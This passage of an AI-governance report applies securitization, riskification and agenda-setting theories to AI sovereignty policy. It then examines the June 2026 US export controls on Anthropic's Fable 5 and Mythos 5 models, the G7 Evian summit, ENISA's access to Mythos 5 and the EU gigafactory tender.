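Audiences abroad can also reject a framing. American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max (2025, *High vs. Low AGI*) thinks their success depends on whether European companies, publics and policymakers accept this framing despite their good experiences with the technology.

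Thierry Balzacq, one of the three reviewers, also stresses context. A claim may persuade people at one time and sound absurd at another, and its force also depends on who makes it. Researchers still disagree about how much power the word "security" has by itself. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a split between "philosophical" and "sociological" camps during the theory's 35-year history. The sociological view, which gives more weight to circumstances, fits the European case better, because Virkkunen's warning would have sounded far-fetched before the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost a Microsoft email account.

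Other researchers focus less on speeches than on the daily work of officials. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence staff who treated migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one connected problem. Because these officials saw all four as security matters, they neglected other explanations, such as social inequality. Tugba Basaran found that governments had used ordinary laws to create the airport waiting zones where they hold people at the border. By that standard, the Commission's proposed sovereignty tiers for cloud providers could count as securitization after all. This wider definition covers more of what governments do, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any new rule could serve as evidence for it.

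### Defending against a threat or managing a risk

Officials can take a danger seriously without treating it as an enemy. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that governments often do this with climate change, and that it is a distinct kind of politics rather than a weak form of securitization. In Corry's terms, a threat directly causes harm, and the natural response is to defend against it. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is long-term precaution. "Riskification" means presenting an issue as a risk in this sense. If a gang is breaking into hospital networks, a government that sees a threat will try to find and stop the gang, while one that sees a risk will pay hospitals to update their software, keep backups and train their staff.

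The early AI summits belong mostly to risk politics, because the measures they produced did not suspend any normal rules. The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophe, but its signatories responded with testing and shared research, and companies at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds for their own models. Deogin points out that most AI safety work, including technical standards, evaluations and international reports, is similarly undramatic, and fears that officials would push it aside if they came to see AI as a race for national survival.

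Sovereignty policy involves both responding to threats and managing risks. The "kill switch" is a threat from an identifiable actor. But when a country maps its dependence on foreign suppliers and then diversifies them, it is managing risk by Corry's definition, because it changes the conditions that make a cut-off harmful. Governments can therefore shift their focus from safety to sovereignty without shifting from calm precaution to emergency politics.

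Riskification and securitization are also hard to tell apart in practice. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, use pandemic lockdowns to illustrate riskification, because the authorities explained these precautions openly and the public saw them as legitimate. Deogin uses the same lockdowns as an example of securitization. A lockdown is both a precaution and an exceptional measure, so researchers who classify AI policies this way need to say which feature they are using.

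### Why appeals to humanity's survival often lose

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver wrote about macrosecuritization, which is securitization in the name of something larger than a state. During the Cold War, for example, leaders claimed to be defending the West or socialism. The largest possible referent object, or thing to be defended, is humanity.

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. His dissertation covered the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. According to its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world body has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear competing stories about whether the technology endangers everyone,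 so that states should restrain themselves together, or a rival endangers the nation, so that it must stay ahead. Sears found that attempts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), three things influence which framing prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic interest groups have over the government, and what leaders believe. After the Second World War, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some for a world government. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to the same summary. By the time most people recognised the danger of nuclear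 weapons, governments had built their defence policies around them, and getting rid of them had become difficult and costly.

The record is mixed. Deogin reports that Sears examined ten cases in other work, and counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are stricter. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The judgment depends largely on the standard for success. A treaty that keeps most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons limits their spread but does not remove the danger.

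The link between national framing and failure is also partly built into Sears's definition of failure. An attempt fails, by this definition, if states do too little to reduce or neutralise the danger, and governments that put national advantage first will usually do too little about a shared danger. Rivalry between great powers could cause both the national framing and the inaction, which would be consistent with Sears's first condition, the balance of power.

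Governments also neglect rare catastrophes for a simpler reason, whoever the victims are. The summary of the 2026 article calls it the "tragedy of the uncommons". Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues reported in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and something they could do nothing about. By the same reasoning, an AI company or a government could conclude at every step that taking one more is probably safe.

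Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that protecting a nation and protecting humanity often overlap in nuclear policy, since a state cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. Exceptional powers can still do harm when they are claimed for humanity, because some government or agency would have to hold them and most of humanity would have no vote in choosing it. Sears took a largely positive view of treating existential risks as security issues, as Hobson and Corry (2023) observe in *Existential security*.

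### From humanity to the state

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking of any security claim, "Security for whom?" At Bletchley the answer was people in general, including users of AI systems and anyone an attacker might harm with them. When officials talk about AI sovereignty, the answer is usually the state or, for the European Commission, a union of states. Changing who or what is to be protected, which the theory calls the referent object, changes which events count as problems. If a domestically built chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice, it harms the user but leaves the state's control over its technology intact.

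The framing also changes the supposed source of danger. Deogin shows this by counting words in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to win the race to superintelligence. The essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner did warn about losing control of AI, and Deogin's count doesn't measure how much space those warnings take up. But his proposed remedy was for America to lead, which is hard to combine with slowing down.

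But Sears's findings don't directly apply to every country that wants sovereign AI. Sears studied great powers that feared each other, whereas India and the EU mostly fear depending on suppliers, including those of a friendly country. Neither has to get ahead of the United States to become less vulnerable to being cut off. Reducing their dependence may still leave them less time and money for shared dangers, even if they aren't hostile to anyone. Research on agendas is a better guide to that kind of neglect than research on security.

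### How issues get onto the agenda and stay off it

Ministers, cabinets and summits can follow fewer subjects at once than a ministry, which has separate offices for dozens of them. A new subject therefore often pushes out an old one that nobody has solved or rejected. In the short Delhi declaration, for example, every sentence on skills or energy used space that negotiators could have given to cyberattacks.

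The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed health and transport officials in Washington in the late 1970s. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policymaking as three streams. In the problem stream, officials notice conditions through statistics, disasters and complaints. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. An issue has its best chance of being taken up when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs wait for these windows, and many already have a favourite solution and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

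Kingdon's account suggests why governments might take up dependence on foreign AI more readily than loss of control. Both risks have a problem stream, which for loss of control includes AISI's laboratory incident of July 2026, but their policy streams are very different. A government that worries about dependence can buy chips, build a data centre or rewrite its procurement rules, and companies such as Nvidia are ready to sell it what it needs. There are fewer finished proposals for dealing with loss of control, and nobody earns much by selling them. Balzacq and colleagues report that Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert have used the three streams to distinguish between the audiences in securitization. Experts, elected politicians and the public each have to accept something different before a policy passes.

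In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how policies change after long periods of stability. They traced the changes to two things that reinforce each other: how people understand an issue (the policy image) and which institution has authority over it (the policy venue). Nuclear power in the United States is one of their main cases. In the 1950s most people associated it with progress and cheap electricity, and a small group of specialists in one agency and one congressional committee controlled it. As opponents spread an image of danger, courts, state regulators and other committees took an interest. The resulting hearings and lawsuits gave the dangers more publicity and further weakened the original group.

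The same thing can happen with AI. Ministers who see AI mainly as a hazard will tend to give it to people who test things, while those who see it as a matter of dependence will give it to industry ministries and procurement officers, whose training and budgets are for other purposes. For instance, an official who assesses reliance on non-EU firms under the Commission's proposed cloud law will learn a lot about ownership but very little about whether a model can help someone attack a hospital. Once responsibility for AI has moved, the old risk may stay neglected even if the public starts to worry about it again.

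E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that some conflicts never become political because every political organisation favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others. He called this the "mobilization of bias". When people divide along one line, they stop dividing along another. A safety debate divides those who build AI systems from those the systems might harm, and both groups exist in every country. A sovereignty debate divides countries from each other, which puts a national AI company on the same side as the citizens it might harm. Ministers who have praised the company as a national champion will find it awkward to impose strict tests on it.

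Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power can also keep issues from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. The minutes would show no conflict and no use of power. Matthew Crenson later studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on one company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the issue, although U.S. Steel itself said little. Relying on a single AI supplier could similarly discourage a government from raising the risks of that supplier's systems.

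Such silences are hard to study because an issue that someone has kept off the agenda looks the same as one that nobody cares about. Crenson dealt with this by comparing two similar towns. Without such a comparison, the absence of "risk" and "safety" from the draft Delhi declaration can't show whether a delegation proposed the words and lost, expected to lose and kept quiet, or never thought of proposing them.

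### What "safety" turns into in three jurisdictions

Once a risk reaches the agenda, officials have to turn it into something they can inspect, license or fund. Guo and Zhang argue that theorists of securitization have neglected this stage. Guo and Zhang expected each government to handle AI according to its existing habits, so governments would act differently even when they used the same word. To test this, they collected laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

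Their method measures which terms appear close together. A program joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms and then moved a window of 15 terms along each text. For any two terms it compared how often they shared a window with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

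P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms are unrelated, and a score of 1 means they always occur together. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. By chance, they would appear together in about 213 windows, but they do so in 715, which gives a score of 0.52.

Guo and Zhang also linked the terms into networks and calculated each term's degree centrality and eigenvector centrality. A term has high degree centrality if it is linked to many others, and high eigenvector centrality if it is linked to other well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang treat eigenvector centrality as a sign of where officials exercise power.

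| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

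According to one analysis, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States treats it as an engineering system whose failures each sector has to manage, and China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. The analysis concludes that these conceptions of AI differ too much for countries to coordinate through technical adjustments alone.

The American finding about robustness and reliability depends on a single occurrence of each term in the American texts. Each term appears in exactly 15 windows, and with 15-term windows that means it occurs once. "Harm" occurs 72 times there but scores only 0.18. Guo and Zhang don't give the size of their corpus, but their formula and counts imply about 2,000 windows for the United States, 6,200 for China and 7,400 for the EU. The European result is far better supported, although the AI Act's repeated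 phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" probably explains much of it. The Chinese texts would mix safety and security whatever the government's policy was, because *anquan* means both in everyday Chinese.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from enforcement, that they left out smaller powers, and that they studied a short period. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 during that period, in January 2025, so the American texts don't describe a single policy. The claim about coordination also seems too strong, since the United States and the EU agreed in Seoul on a network of safety institutes. The study does support the claim that officials, at least in the EU, govern AI through procedures they already have. Those procedures suit harms that a product check can catch better than harms that appear only after an agent has been running for weeks.

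### Two questions for predicting which risks governments take up

According to these theories, two features of a risk should matter when a government adopts the sovereignty frame. The first is whether officials can name a foreign state, firm or group whose decision causes the harm. A named culprit gives a securitizing actor the threat it needs, and makes the conflict one between countries instead of within one. The second is whether a state can largely protect itself through its own laws, spending and purchases. If it can, ministers can propose measures that their own parliament can approve.

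The two-by-two table below, which is original to this report, sorts the nine risks from the first section into groups and gives a prediction for each group.

| | One state can largely protect itself | One state cannot protect itself alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable foreign author** | Supply cut-off; foreign access to data; exclusion of languages and peoples. *Prediction: strong uptake* | Misuse for cyber or biological attack. *Prediction: money for national defence, few shared rules* |
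| **No identifiable foreign author** | Surveillance and discrimination by a state at home; job loss; environmental cost. *Prediction: uptake depends on domestic politics* | Loss of control; accidents in widely used models. *Prediction: weakest uptake* |

Several placements are debatable. A foreign developer that leaves out a small language counts as an author because it made a choice, but it probably meant no harm. As with the power plant in Deogin's example, people may react less strongly to a by-product than to a hostile act, so a supply cut-off would probably get more attention than language exclusion. Cyber and biological misuse has a foreign author only if investigators can trace it abroad, and an untraceable attack belongs with loss of control. Accidents and loss of control often start with a foreign company's model, but the company does not want the harm. Environmental harm is split,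 because a government can regulate a data centre's water and electricity use but cannot stop climate change by itself.

The predictions apply to governments that have adopted the sovereignty frame. "Uptake" means progress through four steps: naming a risk, funding work on it, measuring it and making binding rules. The Delhi summit can't confirm the predictions, because its results were known before the tool existed. Later decisions and older cases from other fields are fairer tests.

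The prediction is that governments will make progress on all four steps, including budgets and binding rules, for supply cut-off, foreign data access and language exclusion. It would be wrong if governments talked about dependence for several years without paying for alternatives or restricting foreign suppliers. It would also be much less convincing if the spending turned out to have begun well before governments started talking about sovereignty, since the framing could then hardly have caused it.

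Governments should respond to attacks from abroad with cyber defence, export controls and agreements among allies. A binding agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, with a way to check that each side obeyed, would count against the tool.

Government attention to domestic surveillance, job loss and local environmental damage should depend more on organised groups than on the frame. Where trade unions are strong, for example, job loss may get plenty of attention even in a country that talks constantly about sovereignty. This prediction would be wrong if attention to these risks rose and fell with sovereignty talk, regardless of what unions, courts and campaigners did.

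Under a sovereignty framing, loss of control and widespread accidents should get the least government action. Governments may keep mentioning these risks but commit little money and few binding rules to them. The clearest evidence against this would be a government that put sovereignty at the centre of its AI policy and, in the same years, gave its testers more staff and the legal power to stop a dangerous model, including one built at home. A single serious accident might prompt this, since disasters have often opened what Kingdon calls policy windows. One such exception would not be enough to reject the tool, but a general pattern of governments doing this without a disaster would be.

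## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, three days before the G7 leaders met in France. Governments therefore faced a possible hazard and a loss of access at the same time.

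### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

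On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

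Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. It considered the weakness minor and said that the US government and the UK's AISI had helped test the safeguards before the launch. British users lost access even though their government had helped with safety testing.

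Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard for Fable 5. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If that account is right, CAISI's view of the old safeguards does not explain why the government had acted against the model. The new safeguard also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

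The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
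| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with access for other partners still under discussion |

### An export licence for a conversation

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which American export-control law lets the Commerce Department use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the result as the worldwide withdrawal of a technology through a secret letter. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

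The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep goods and technology away from foreign military intelligence services.

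Neither ground fit well. Export controls usually apply to things that somebody hands over, such as a machine or a program's source code. Fable 5's users get answers, but not the source code or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

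The restriction on foreigners inside the United States depended on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law can treat the release as an export to that person's home country. The question is whether letting someone use a model "releases" the technology behind it.

The government's best argument involves distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A user might acquire some of the technology this way without ever seeing the weights. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that computers run, and the deemed export rules do not cover that version. Harvard Law Review therefore thinks the comparison with ordinary software does not help the government.

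The military-intelligence regulation was a poor match for a different reason. It covers a set of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick's order applied to all foreigners, including those from close allies. Mayer Brown thinks officials had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

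The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of model weights through general, published rules. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, saying it had "stifled American innovation". In June 2026, the administration had no published rule for frontier models and instead sent a letter to one company.

On 18 June members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department, concerned about the effect of this "significant new application of export control authorities" on American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week after that, without settling whether it had the power to impose them.

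The case also differs from securitization in the 1998 sense, because Lutnick acted without waiting for an audience to accept the threat. He used powers that Congress had already granted, and officials defended the decision afterwards. The case is closer to Basaran's airport waiting zones, which also rested on ordinary law. Officials who can act this way have little need to persuade anyone in advance, at home or at an international summit.

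### Three ways to describe the same capability

Nobody in the dispute denied that Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the parties disagreed about what kind of problem this was.

The American government gave two explanations for the cutoff. In the letter, Lutnick cited laws about foreign military intelligence. In public, officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and said they wanted new models to meet national security standards. These explanations call for different remedies. A restriction based on nationality makes some sense if the danger comes from foreign spies. But an American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal can, so the obvious remedy for a weak safeguard is a better one. The dispute ended with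 a better safeguard, although it had begun with a rule about nationality.

In Europe, the cut-off added to existing worries about dependence. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Europe needed to catch up on technology, according to *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026). The European Commission used "kill switch" rhetoric that month, and Roberto Viola warned of a harder European stance, but the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, stressed partnership. She said that Europe and the United States relied on each other's technology and had connected financial systems, so both would benefit if people could safely use the best models, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). The Commission thus wanted both continued access to American models and alternatives to them.

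Anthropic presented the dispute as a problem of process. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if officials recalled every model with a comparable weakness, almost nobody could release new models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and much of the public information about the weakness and its repair comes from the company. Its complaint about the process is easier to check. The letter contained no reasons, and the law Lutnick cited was not written for AI models.

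### The G7 summit at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that, for the first time, founders and chief executives of several AI companies joined them for a working session. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, along with the head of a leading AI company from each G7 member and one from India. Bitter reads the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. The session's title, "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of AI", combined safety with development (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit*, 2026).

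The leaders adopted nine statements. None was specifically on AI, but one, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), contains a paragraph about it. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, particularly in finance, and its effects on productivity and jobs. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information, "as appropriate", about recent developments in frontier models.

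The leaders did not mention the American restrictions in this statement. They did call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities. They also promised to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies, but that passage was mainly about unfair trade practices.

At the opening dinner, delegates talked privately with Lutnick and other American representatives about a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. These partners would be exempt from the ban on foreign users. Diplomats told Reuters that they could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

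Over lunch on the last day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a broader proposal, an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The lunch produced no binding agreement.

The French president gave a third version at the end of the summit. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) wanted better regulation of frontier models to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity, but said "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He described a platform where democracies would agree on common standards and share what they learned about security risks, and said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

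All three proposals separated countries that could be trusted with the models from those that could not. None of them included China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The leaders at Evian had moved away from treating AI as a danger to everyone. They wanted to govern the danger within a group of allies, rather than simply pursue national self-reliance.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

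At Evian, diplomats had used "trusted partners" to mean foreign countries and companies that wanted to get around the ban. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that there were now enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. According to *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026), the phrase here meant major American companies and government agencies.

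OpenAI used the phrase on the same day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The company showed the model to the government before the launch and told officials which partners would take part. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. According to Axios, it also complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable.

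OpenAI limited its release after a government request, without an export order. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers. After what had happened to Anthropic, though, a company could reasonably wonder what would follow if it refused.

The G7 continued to discuss AI through the autumn, with more attention to its risks than to access:

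- In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation to work on AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).
- In October, the G7 finance ministers decided to hold practice exercises on AI risks, but they did not announce a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).
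- On 20 October, the digital ministers, including the American representative, discussed the security of frontier models. The French chair's statement named cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, as 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reported from Japan.
- On 9 November, Canada's government published the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

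The Delhi declaration, eight months before the October statement, had not mentioned any of these dangers. But the October statement was a chair's summary and committed governments to little. The ministers discussed sharing information on incidents and measures that developers could take before and after releasing a model. A high-level group to coordinate the G7's work was only an option. The Japanese report does not mention an access scheme.

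As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the United States accepted any foreign government as a trusted partner under the scheme discussed at Evian. The scheme was meant as an exemption from the controls, so it became less urgent once they ended.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency gets Mythos 5

One European body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, did gain access to the more restricted model, through negotiations that had started before the American order. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access to Anthropic's Mythos technology. Anthropic offered the agency a place in Project Glasswing at the end of that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep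 the model secure.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

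It is hard to tell how much of the delay the US government caused. The security talks would have taken time anyway. But on 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about access for other partners, including foreign ones.

The EU also had some leverage. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson had said the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, would use its new powers to obtain access if necessary. Those powers took effect on 2 August, five weeks before the announcement. The Commission has not said whether the powers made a difference, and the arrangement with Anthropic was voluntary.

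ENISA's access may also be incomplete. Neither side has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, and versions with different safeguards can give different results. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that it is unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. ENISA's access also doesn't help a European bank that wants to use the model to find flaws in its own systems. In mid-June, no European bank had access to Mythos, according to Rose and colleagues.

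### The hazard, or the list of users?

By the end of June, the American government had influenced what Fable 5 would do and who could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned to the public with an extra safeguard, which reduced the hazard whatever the user's nationality. Mythos 5 returned to a list of approved organisations, without a comparable public change to its safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners from the start, but the government now had a say in who was on the list.

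A list of this kind can be a reasonable safety measure, since a hospital's security team needs a model that finds software flaws and a criminal gang should not have one. Nationality is a much cruder way to decide who gets access. The order of 12 June cut off foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, and it would have let American attackers keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality.

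There was some progress on all four steps of governing cyber misuse. Officials named it as a risk, and both CAISI and ENISA had people to test models for it. CAISI measured the safeguards, although the public learned its verdict from Anthropic. In the United States, the binding rule was the weakest step, because the licence requirement lasted only 18 days. Afterwards, Anthropic voluntarily promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, share information about misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The EU had enforceable obligations for the most powerful models from August, but the AI Office had only 36 people to begin enforcing them.

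This fits the two-by-two table's prediction for cyber misuse, but like the Delhi summit, it came too early to be a real test.

The danger of another cut-off was less well governed. Leaders discussed it at Evian but left it out of the paragraph on AI in their growth statement, and they agreed on no rule requiring the United States to warn its allies or give reasons next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to list every internal tool that might call a restricted model, directly or through another supplier, and decide what would replace it. European governments could prepare in a similar way, and they were also spending heavily on alternatives. But a complete list of dependencies would not have given a government the right to keep using Fable 5 on 12 June.

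## Which risks gain attention when AI is a sovereignty issue?

Governments that treat AI as a sovereignty issue worry most about harm from relying on foreigners. A supplier might cut them off, a foreign court might demand their data, and a foreign model might work badly in their languages. Officials often also cite hidden foreign influence in models and the loss of income to foreign firms. All five risks can be blamed on foreigners and could be addressed at home, so based on the two-by-two table, we would expect governments to take them up readily.

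Governments have so far been quicker to name these risks than to fund remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the risks than for others.

### Supply cut-offs and the European gigafactories

A government can order a company to stop serving foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026, or a company can decide to stop on its own. Scale AI, an American firm that hires people online to label training data, once shut entire countries out of its platform overnight without explanation, according to Yew and colleagues. The United States is also vulnerable to being cut off. China's export controls on rare earths showed how heavily American industry relies on Chinese minerals, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels.

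The main remedy is public computing power. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids from companies to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. The tender calls for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public bodies would not own the sites. They would promise to buy computing time, and this guaranteed income should help attract more than €20 billion in private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the public partnership that buys Europe's supercomputers.

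The usual figure for the whole project is €30 billion, including about €10 billion of public money. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which Open Future says member states are expected to match. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a dispute over that budget was holding up the plan when the leaders met in November. EuroHPC JU had just postponed one of its two bidding deadlines to February 2027 to give governments time to find the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

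The gigafactories would have helped little during the June cut-off, because customers lost a model and not the computers to run one. A European data centre could have offered them a different model, but it could not have run Fable 5 without Anthropic's weights. The gigafactories' chips will also come from the United States (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Still, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on a foreign online service. A company can switch off a service in minutes, but installed chips generally keep working, so an export ban would take years to have its full effect.

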